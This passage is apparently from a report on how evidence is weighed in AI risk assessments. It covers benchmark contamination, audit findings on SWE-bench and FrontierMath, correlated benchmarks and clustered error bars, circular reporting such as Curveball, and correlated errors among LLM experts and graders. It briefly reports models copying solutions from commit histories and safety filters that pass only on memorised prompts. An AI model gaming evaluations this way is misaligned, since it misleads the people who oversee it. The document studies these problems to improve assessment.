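An unskilled model therefore scores high on D with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and on both benchmarks with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.406.

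| High scores on | Probability of these scores if the model is unskilled | Probability that the model is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.46 | 68% |
| D and E, treated as independent | 0.46² ≈ 0.21 | 83% |
| D and E, with the common source | 0.406 | 71% |
| D and a benchmark of unpublished problems | 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.046 | 96% |

E adds less than 3 percentage points to D, because a model that memorised the solutions to one benchmark also memorised the solutions to the other. A benchmark of unpublished problems adds 27 percentage points.

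If the assessors learn that the model did memorise the solutions, they know it would have got both high scores whether or not it was skilled. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the scores are not evidence for or against skill, and the probability that the model is skilled returns to 50%.

Memorised attacks could still matter for the risk entry, since a model might repeat a published attack to a novice who wouldn't have found or understood it alone. However, neither D nor E tests whether models help novices in this way.

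### The direction of the error

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so in a misuse entry it tends to overstate the risk. On a safety test, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the published prompts may refuse those and comply with new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that safety filters could do far worse on new prompts than on public ones, possibly because of contamination.

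Faulty answer keys usually understate ability, because they reject correct work. One public problem from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, contained an error in its statement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly answered the problem as written. If a low score is the main evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such errors make the model look safer than it is. Some answer keys are too lenient and pass incomplete work, which overstates ability.

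These errors don't simply cancel out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't clearly ask for, so a model could write a correct fix and still fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and its reasoning included information from the software's release notes about when the parameter was introduced. The flawed test therefore favoured a model that had seen the material over models that hadn't.

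### What the audits found

Several audits in 2026 looked for errors in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified in February and recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after a second audit, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, published a corrected version in June with *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an outsider's separate audit of all of SWE-bench Pro.

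| Benchmark | Design of the audit | Result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs | At least 59.4% flawed | None reported |
| SWE-bench Pro | A filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, then AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task, reviewed those | 27.4% of all tasks broken by the agents' review, 34.1% by the engineers' | 15–24% unsolvable |
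| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review, then human review | Errors in 42% of problems | Only 12 problems are public |

The 59.4% applies only to a set of SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI chose because its model had struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the flaws may explain much of the slowdown.

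OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had been trained on the problems. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original fix, and up to 15 turns to get each model to output what it had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The test shows that all three were trained on some of the material, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

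Models appear to pass many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%, but the best pass rate was 80.3%. The top model must therefore have passed broken tasks equal to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or 14.4% by the engineers' count. Tasks whose tests check too little explain part of this, but they make up only 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

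The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro are only partly independent. The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the filter's analysis, but both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so neither could find a flaw in the other 445. The outsider's audit covered the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of tasks had ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests. Without the tasks whose tests check too little, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% therefore has some outside support, though the outsider's figure is lower and the categories don't match exactly.

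Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems and removed 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board while rankings stayed similar, as expected if the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Most of the problems are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

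### Shared ability or shared error

Scores on different benchmarks would be correlated even if no benchmark were contaminated, because some models are better than others at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how Ruan and colleagues used this pattern in 2024 to condense many benchmark scores into a few components, which they then used to predict how models would perform on new tasks. Kearns argues that the main component was largely a proxy for model size.

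More recent analyses find the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and one factor accounted for 79% of the variation. Models' scores on that factor closely followed their release dates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models, but both analyses used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results aren't fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a knowledge benchmark in a small sample of models.

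Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, express this overlap as a single number. If λᵢ is the share of variation that component *i* accounts for, then

effective dimensionality = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard were equivalent to 1.7 independent scores, on a scale where six unrelated scores would give 6 and six that ranked models identically would give 1. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. The number depends on which models are included. Across 4,576 models, the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark had a correlation of about 0.5 with one of its reasoning benchmarks, but in a selected group of 188 models the correlation was −0.64.

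None of these figures shows whether benchmarks agree because of shared ability or shared error. If every pair of ten hypothetical benchmarks had Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, 79% of the variance in each score would be common to all ten and 21% would be specific to that benchmark. The common part could be entirely ability, or 50 percentage points of ability and 29 of shared error, such as error from differences in how much of the test material each model had seen.

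| What the benchmarks have in common | Variance due to ability: one score | Average of nine | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 79% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Ability and shared error | 50% | 61.5% | 61.7% |

The tenth benchmark adds almost nothing, whether the benchmarks share only the ability they measure or also share an error. In the first case, nine benchmarks have already measured the ability well, and in the second, a tenth with the same error can't remove that error. The correlations are identical in both cases, so assessors need other evidence to tell whether the benchmarks share an error.

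Rewording benchmark questions can help show whether memorised wording explains the differences between models' scores. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Memorised wording therefore explains little of the difference between these models, which makes shared ability a more likely explanation. But the models are from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and a ranking wouldn't change if contamination raised every score equally. Equal inflation may not matter to somebody choosing between models, but a risk entry usually concerns what one model can do, so all of the inflation counts as error.

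Zhu also tested how much a further benchmark adds, using four that represent paid professional work. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation on these benchmarks, and a three-factor summary predicted 81%. The remainder might reflect a distinct ability, but *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) cautions that a benchmark can also be hard to predict because its scores are noisy. Zhu recommends that makers of a new benchmark check whether it forms its own factor after adjusting for release date, and whether several factors predict its scores better than a single average. The four work benchmarks failed the first check. They passed the second with the best-fitting statistical methods but not with some others.

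For the invented entry, a tenth benchmark of security problems would probably add less evidence than a benchmark of how well the model guides a beginner.

### Checks for contamination and what they miss

Developers can search their training data for test items. *K2-Horizon*'s developers scanned for 208 benchmarks and found matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. They acknowledge that the search can't find paraphrased or translated items. Developers can also miss exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of one benchmark's test set, word for word, in Olmo 3's training data, an error its developers have since fixed. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried published filtering methods on the reworded duplicates they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

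A search that compares meaning can find more contamination than one that compares wording. The developers of the Nemotron 3.5 models ran such a search on data for the later stages of training. They removed only 0.09% of the samples, but the removed samples matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Outsiders can rarely run these searches, because most leading developers don't publish their training data.

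Researchers can test for contamination without access to the training data by paraphrasing the test questions. If a model does much better on the original wording than on a paraphrase, it has probably memorised the original. Xiao and Cheng checked this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models did about 19 percentage points better on the original wording, after subtracting the gap for an untouched Llama 2 model. The subtraction is necessary because paraphrasing can make questions harder. On one benchmark, even the untouched models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases.

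The method flagged none of the eight models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, although newly written questions of the same type did expose the problem. It can also miss contamination that Llama 2 shares, because the subtraction removes it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites an audit that found significant contamination in Llama 2 for over 16% of MMLU, one of the four benchmarks in the study.

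Questions written after a model's training data was collected can't have been in that data. They can still closely resemble older questions, and a model may do worse on them only because they are harder. They also become contaminated for any later model that trains on copies of them. Private questions stay uncontaminated for longer, provided that nobody with access leaks them or trains on them, but errors in them can go unnoticed, as happened with FrontierMath.

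*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method covers every kind of contamination, and that "no contamination detected" means only that a given method found none with the access it had. The phrase is much more informative in a risk entry if the assessors also state which search the developers ran and whether it could have found paraphrases.

### Related questions within one benchmark

Dependence between questions also affects the error bars on a single score. The usual standard error assumes that each question is drawn independently from all the questions the testers could have asked. But some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so the benchmark provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

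Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as a cluster:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) ]

Here SE is the usual standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the usual standard error is about right.

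Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Source of the clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions per passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in many languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Several questions per passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

For DROP, the usual 95% confidence interval was only a third as wide as it should have been. The correction for RACE-H is small, so assessors can't guess the size of a correction from the question format alone.

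If every cluster has *m* questions and scores within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the formula simplifies to

SE(clustered) ≈ SE × √[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose the invented benchmark D has 400 problems, ten from each of 40 repositories, and the model solves 70%. The usual standard error, which treats the problems as independent, is 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 65.5% to 74.5%. If problems from the same repository have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 4.4 points and the interval is about 61% to 79%. A warning level of 65% would be below the first interval but inside the second.

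E has another 400 problems from the same 40 repositories. Suppose the model solves 70% of these too, and the correlation between problems from the same repository is also 0.3 across the two benchmarks. Assessors who pool the scores have to treat each repository as one cluster of 20 problems. The standard error then falls only from 4.4 to 4.2 points, whereas the usual formula would give 1.6. Assessors can make this correction only if they know which questions are related, and this isn't always obvious. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that many benchmarks contain questions with similar wording or nearly the same effect on how models rank, even when the questions don't share a passage.

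Clustering corrects the width of the interval but not its centre. If the model memorised solutions from all 40 repositories, its scores on all of them are too high, and so is the centre of the interval.

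## One dataset, event or model behind several sources

Benchmarks D and E overlap because their problems came from the same repositories. Written reports can also overlap if several of them repeat one person's claim or analyse the same dataset. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when a claim reaches them again by a second route and seems to be independent confirmation.

### One informant and a hundred reports

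One informant, known as Curveball, was behind many of the reports that helped mislead US agencies about Iraq. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the official inquiry into that failure, he was an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. That service shared its notes with the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which sent almost 100 reports based on them to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each.

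In October 2002 the agencies stated that Iraq had mobile weapons factories and attributed this to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four sources, but one of them, Curveball, had provided nearly all the information. The Defense Department had already issued a notice that a second source was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts kept using it. A third took back his statements in 2003. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence of the factories.

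The agencies' wording became more confident as the claim was repeated. A December 2000 report mentioned "a single source" and warned that the agencies couldn't confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, analysts relying on Curveball said that Iraq continued to produce at least three such agents. The WMD Commission adds that a series of articles on one topic in the President's daily briefing gives an impression of confirmation, even if all the information comes from one person.

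Officials also relied on checks that nobody had made. The Defense Department's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to validate Curveball. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible. That was apparently all they meant when they called him "credible", but a lay reader would have thought they meant he was reliable. When the foreign intelligence service's representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, the chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the assessment.

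Another CIA officer objected that some of the apparent confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the site he described. A former worker could describe a site correctly whether or not it made weapons, so an accurate description has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the weapons claim. Images of the site were a better check because they didn't depend on him. They showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, but analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall as a deception.

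After the invasion, the reasoning became fully circular. Troops found two trailers, which the CIA presented as evidence of a weapons programme. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said that some components resembled those he had described, so the evidence meant to support his account now relied on his own word. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

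### Trials that appear more than once

Researchers can create a similar illusion by publishing the same data repeatedly. *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues, 1997) looked for repeats among 84 published reports of trials of ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery. Nine trials had been published 23 times in total, and none of the repeats clearly referred to the original. The reports seemed to cover 11,980 patients given the drug, but the actual number was 8,645.

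To measure the effect on a meta-analysis, they used the most frequently repeated comparison, of a 4 mg injection with a placebo. The number needed to treat is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one who would otherwise have vomited, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

| Reports pooled | Number needed to treat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trials that appeared once | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
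| Original reports of 3 trials that appeared repeatedly | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| All 19 trials, each counted once | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| All 25 reports, including 6 repeats | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

Double counting made the drug look better, because researchers had published the trials with the most favourable results more than once. It also made the result look too precise, which would have been the main effect if they had republished trials at random. The estimate from the 19 trials, 6.4, lies outside the confidence interval from all 25 reports.

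Tramèr and colleagues describe the fall from 6.4 to 4.9 as a 23% overestimate of the drug's effect, but the repeats inflated the number of patients who benefit by about 31%. A number needed to treat of 6.4 means that the drug benefits about 15.6 patients in every 100, and 4.9 means about 20.4.

The repeats were hard to spot. Four pairs of identical trials had no author in common, and other repeats gave different patient numbers or mixed old data with new. The drug's manufacturer had apparently sponsored all nine trials, but its list of studies didn't distinguish originals from repeats. Tramèr and colleagues had to write to the authors, and some never replied. Two reports having different authors is therefore poor evidence that their data are different.

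Reviewers can also count a trial twice through their own error. In *Overstating the evidence*, Senn (2009) found several examples in leading medical journals. One review of drugs for lung disease included both a trial and an earlier meta-analysis that contained it. A risk entry that cites both a survey of uplift trials and one of the trials in the survey would make the same mistake.

Another review compared short and long courses of antibiotics for ear infections. One of its trials tested two long courses, on 178 and 189 patients, against one short course on 197. The reviewers appear to have entered this as two comparisons, with 375 and 386 patients. This counted the short-course group twice, giving a total of 761 patients when the trial had only 564. AI evaluators could make the same error if they tested two versions of a model against one group of people working without AI and listed the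 results as two separate trials.

Senn didn't try to estimate how common double counting is, though he notes that examples weren't hard to find. He criticises a popular ten-point checklist for reviews because it strongly encourages reviewers to include every relevant study but doesn't explicitly warn them against including one twice. The reviewers he criticises were often leading experts, so he thinks being able to check a review matters more than trusting the people who wrote it. He reported the error in the antibiotics review to the Cochrane Collaboration, which had also published the review, but more than two years later there was no correction.

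*Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* points out that if two studies share only some of their participants, excluding one to remove the overlap also discards the participants who were only in that study.

People who compile AI incidents face a similar choice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, gives each event one number and groups news reports about it under that number, so a widely covered event counts once. Its editors still have to decide what a single event is. For disclosures such as those from Irregular's four clients, the right answer depends on the claim being assessed.

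### Where the four-month figure comes from

In 2026, AISI (a British government institute), the AI Futures Project (a group of forecasters) and Anthropic (an AI developer) each reported that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. All three figures appear to derive from METR's measurements of models' time horizons.

According to a footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI fitted its own curve to METR's results on software tasks, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. This gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

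The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon, 4 months from Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 from Eli Lifland. Both forecasters had previously used 5.5 months and shortened it partly because METR had released a new version of its tests that showed a faster trend. In a comment on the update, the AI Futures Project attributes the half-month gap to how much weight each forecaster gives to a return towards the older, slower trend. They disagree about how to read METR's data, and neither has separate measurements. Even so, replacing Kokotajlo's 4 months with 4.5 moves his forecast for automated coding from June to October 2028.

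Under the heading "Evidence from the outside world", Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rate of "roughly every four months" and compares it with an earlier rate of seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the same seven-month rate for METR's original data. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also links Anthropic's figure to METR's tracking, so the figure very probably comes from METR.

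Anthropic's own examples show how an error in METR's data would spread. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take them 12 hours. That is three doublings in a year, or one every four months. But METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks were twice as high as they should be, Opus 4.6 would manage only 6-hour tasks, which would mean two doublings in the year, or one every six months. The same error would make AISI's curve and the two forecasts too fast.

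Two other estimates come from separate data. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the doubling time was 4.7 months as of February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that applied METR's method to cybersecurity with help from ten professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives roughly 3.5 months for 2025, but that figure is another interpretation of METR's results.

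| Source | Doubling time in months | Measurements | What the source added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, software | 4.2, or 4 with Mythos Preview | METR's | A curve at 80% reliability |
| AI Futures Project | 4 and 4.5 | METR's | Two forecasters' judgement |
| Anthropic | About 4 | Very probably METR's | Examples from its own models |
| Redwood Research | About 3.5 | METR's | A reading of 2025 alone |
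| AISI, cybersecurity | 4.7 | AISI's | New tasks and human times |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 | Lyptus's | New tests with security experts |

The first four rows show how much the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of period, models and reliability, but not how far METR's measurements might be off. The last two rows are more useful for judging that. They support a doubling time of months rather than years, but they give less support to a figure as low as four months, and cybersecurity may progress at a different rate from software in general.

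Even these rows aren't fully independent of METR. All three organisations compare models with the time that people need, and AISI, like METR, has few human timings for its longest tasks. If experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, both would overstate the speed of progress. AISI's other main limitation probably makes it understate that speed. It allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task, and in its larger simulated attacks it found that recent models gain the most from a bigger allowance.

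The figure became harder to trace as journalists and companies repeated it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* introduces the 4.2 months with "According to METR", although AISI had calculated it. A reader who saw both reports could conclude that METR and AISI had each calculated it. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, an adviser at a security company credits the institute with a doubling time of four months for cyber offence. AISI's estimate from its cyber tasks was 4.7 months, so the adviser may have rounded it or used the figure for software.

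Medical researchers have a measure for this kind of overlap. The review *Procalcitonin in Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma* uses it to check how often earlier reviews drew on the same studies. If *c* reviews together cite *r* different studies, and *N* is the number of citations with every repeat included, then

corrected covered area = (*N* − *r*) / (*rc* − *r*)

The result is 0 if no study appears in more than one review and 1 if every review uses every study. The three four-month figures all use one dataset, so *N* = 3, *r* = 1 and *c* = 3, and the overlap is 2/2 = 1. If an assessor also listed AISI's cyber tasks as a second dataset, *N* would be 4 and *r* would be 2, and the overlap would fall to 2/4 = 0.5, even though the three figures would depend on METR as much as before. The measure works only if the assessor lists just the data behind the claim, rather than everything a source mentions.

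The AI Futures Project has since reduced its dependence on METR. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also draws on revenue and on how much AI speeds up developers' work, and it reports a better evidence base and slightly shorter timelines. Those measures have their own problems, but an error in METR's task lengths wouldn't make them wrong.

### Experts who have read the same papers

A panel of experts can also repeat evidence that the assessors already have. In the invented entry, G is the judgement of a panel that read A to F. Suppose for simplicity that only tests A, B and C matter. The earlier calculation, which allowed for their shared elicitation, gave an 83.3% probability that the model can't materially help untrained users. If the panel members reason the same way, they will also say 83.3%.

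An assessor who treats the panel's odds of 5 to 1 as new evidence would count the three tests twice. Starting from even odds, the tests alone give odds of about 5 to 1 that the model is incapable. Multiplying these by the panel's odds gives about 25 to 1, or 96%. The chance that the model is capable then appears to drop from 16.7% to 4%, although nobody has run another test.

The panel may know something that the tests don't cover, such as how criminals choose their tools. Suppose it says 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. Then

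panel's own contribution = 3 / 4.98 ≈ 0.6

The members' additional knowledge multiplied the odds that the model is incapable by 0.6, so it is mild evidence that the model can help. The assessor's new estimate should be 75%, since the panel has already taken the tests into account. This assumes that the panel also started from even odds and gave the three tests the same weight as the assessor did. Real panels rarely state either, but assessors could ask members for one estimate before they read the tests and another afterwards.

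Adding panel members won't necessarily help. Broomell and Budescu's work on correlated experts, described earlier, implies that when people rely on the same information, each extra person soon adds little. If every member has read that three organisations found no material help, and none knows that B and C used the developer's prompts, the members will probably all be overconfident. Discussion may not correct this, because none of them has the missing fact.

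### Fifty experts from one model

Human experts have at least had different careers. Barrett and colleagues tried a cheaper alternative, using a panel of 50 simulated experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. They divided 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, among the experts, but every expert was an instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers, and answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

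The researchers set the model to produce unusually varied answers because good panels should include diverse perspectives. But much of this variety is randomness, which can't correct a mistake the model makes in every role or supply facts from after its training data ended in October 2023. If, for illustration, the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.6, 50 experts would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of sources. Showing the experts each other's answers could make those answers more similar without making them more accurate.

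Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it called 70% probable happened closer to 70% of the time. This is encouraging, particularly because the humans could use more recent information. However, calibration doesn't measure how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. If half of the events happened, a forecaster who said 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

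The panel was wrong more often on questions where the simulated experts disagreed more, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Even if the difference is real, agreement among the 50 isn't a reason for much confidence, because it may mean only that the model gives the same answer whichever expert it simulates.

A panel of different models would be better, but perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors. So did the larger and more accurate models, which an assessor would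 most want on a panel, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that accounts for accurate models agreeing more often simply because they are right. They found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

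Many evaluators use one model to grade another's answers, and Goel and colleagues found that such graders favour models similar to themselves. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a grader passes every correct answer. If the grader also passes a tenth of the wrong ones, the measured score is 82%. If it makes many of the same mistakes as the model and passes half of the wrong ones, the score is 90%. A majority vote of three similar graders would hardly help, since all three would tend to pass the same wrong answers.

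The direction of the error depends on what the grader is checking. On a test of dangerous ability, a grader that passes faulty attack code makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test for unsafe behaviour, a shared blind spot makes the model look safer than it is. To find out how often the grader is wrong, evaluators can have people grade a sample of answers, including some that the grader passed.

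### How readers respond to repetition

Repetition would do less harm if readers automatically discounted it. Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, tested how 344 people respond to it. Participants rated how far they agreed with claims on 20 topics, such as whether golf is a sport, then read invented social media posts and rated the claims again. Four posts always argued for one side, and none, one or four argued against it, depending on the group. The four posts for that side came from one person or four people, and either repeated one argument, reworded slightly, or gave four different arguments.

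The balance of posts had the greatest effect, moving beliefs about twice as much as the number of people who wrote the posts. Varying the arguments didn't help. If anything, participants were slightly more persuaded by one argument repeated four times than by four separate arguments.

This may be rational. Participants couldn't tell whether the four people had relied on the same information. Ransom and colleagues also suggest that the four different arguments may have included some weak ones, which made the whole case look worse. Participants may also have taken the repetition as a sign that the argument was good.

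Earlier research is mixed on whether people notice when sources depend on each other. Ransom and colleagues cite one study in which people took shared information into account, and another, *The illusion of consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), in which people failed to distinguish a true consensus from a false one.

The participants in the 2021 experiment were online volunteers paid a few dollars to judge everyday claims. Professional risk assessors might do better, but they would still need to know where each claim came from. The CIA division chief, also a professional, assumed that Curveball was one source among several.

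## Recording strength and dependence in a risk entry

Readers of a risk register can discount repeated evidence only if the entry records where each piece came from. Current rules and guidance require much of that record but rarely call for assessors to compare pieces of evidence with each other.

### What current documents require

The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its chairs expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

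Under Measure 3.4 of the code, developers estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give a probability distribution, which shows how uncertain they are, but they may also give just a single word such as "moderate". The measure does not require a separate level of confidence. The code accounts for uncertainty mainly through Measure 4.1, under which developers add a safety margin for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". Its examples include weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

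The code does better at recording where evidence comes from. Under Measure 7.3, developers report how they conducted and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what access they gave evaluators. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The European AI Office, which receives these reports, could use them to discover that three tests had the same setup. But the measures on analysing, accepting and reporting risks don't require the developer to point this out or adjust its estimate.

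The code defines independence as a property of organisations. An "independent external" evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. An outside evaluator could meet this definition and still use the developer's prompts, as in test B of the invented entry. One recital encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure for efficiency, which can spread a single fault across several companies' results. The code comes closest to addressing shared errors in its glossary, which lists rerunning evaluations "under different conditions and in different environments" as an example of good practice.

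A weak judgement about one model can also support judgements about later models. A developer may skip some of the code's requirements if a new model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as the reference without having had the full assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the developer was wrong about the reference model, every comparison with it carries the same error.

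US guidance is voluntary and focuses on uncertainty. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warns that measurements of misuse risk may not generalise to real situations. For example, a simple benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* adds that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. Both warnings apply even to a single result. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) combined different kinds of input in "measurement trees", which it presents as a transparent way to summarise them. Such a summary can still count the same information twice if nobody checks whether the inputs overlap.

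*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses one form of dependence. This guidance for outside evaluators, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends varied test questions to reduce the risk that "shared idiosyncrasies affect results". The recommendation concerns questions within a benchmark, and the guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also suggests that other people's results on the same benchmark can help validate a new result. Comparing results in this way can reveal a mistake in running the benchmark, but not a flaw in its questions.

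The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have disclosed about elicitation with what the EU code requires. The disclosures include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber evaluations. Such details let readers judge whether a single test was too weak, but to judge dependence, readers also need to know which tests used the same elicitation.

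Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion in this area would still score only 28%, compared with 75% in risk governance. The gap may exist because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still under development.

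The 17% is for risk analysis and evaluation, which in the study means setting a maximum acceptable risk and turning it into measurable thresholds. It does not grade the quality of developers' evidence, and it is based on what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. The result still matters for grading evidence, because without a stated limit on risk nobody can say how strong the evidence for safety has to be.

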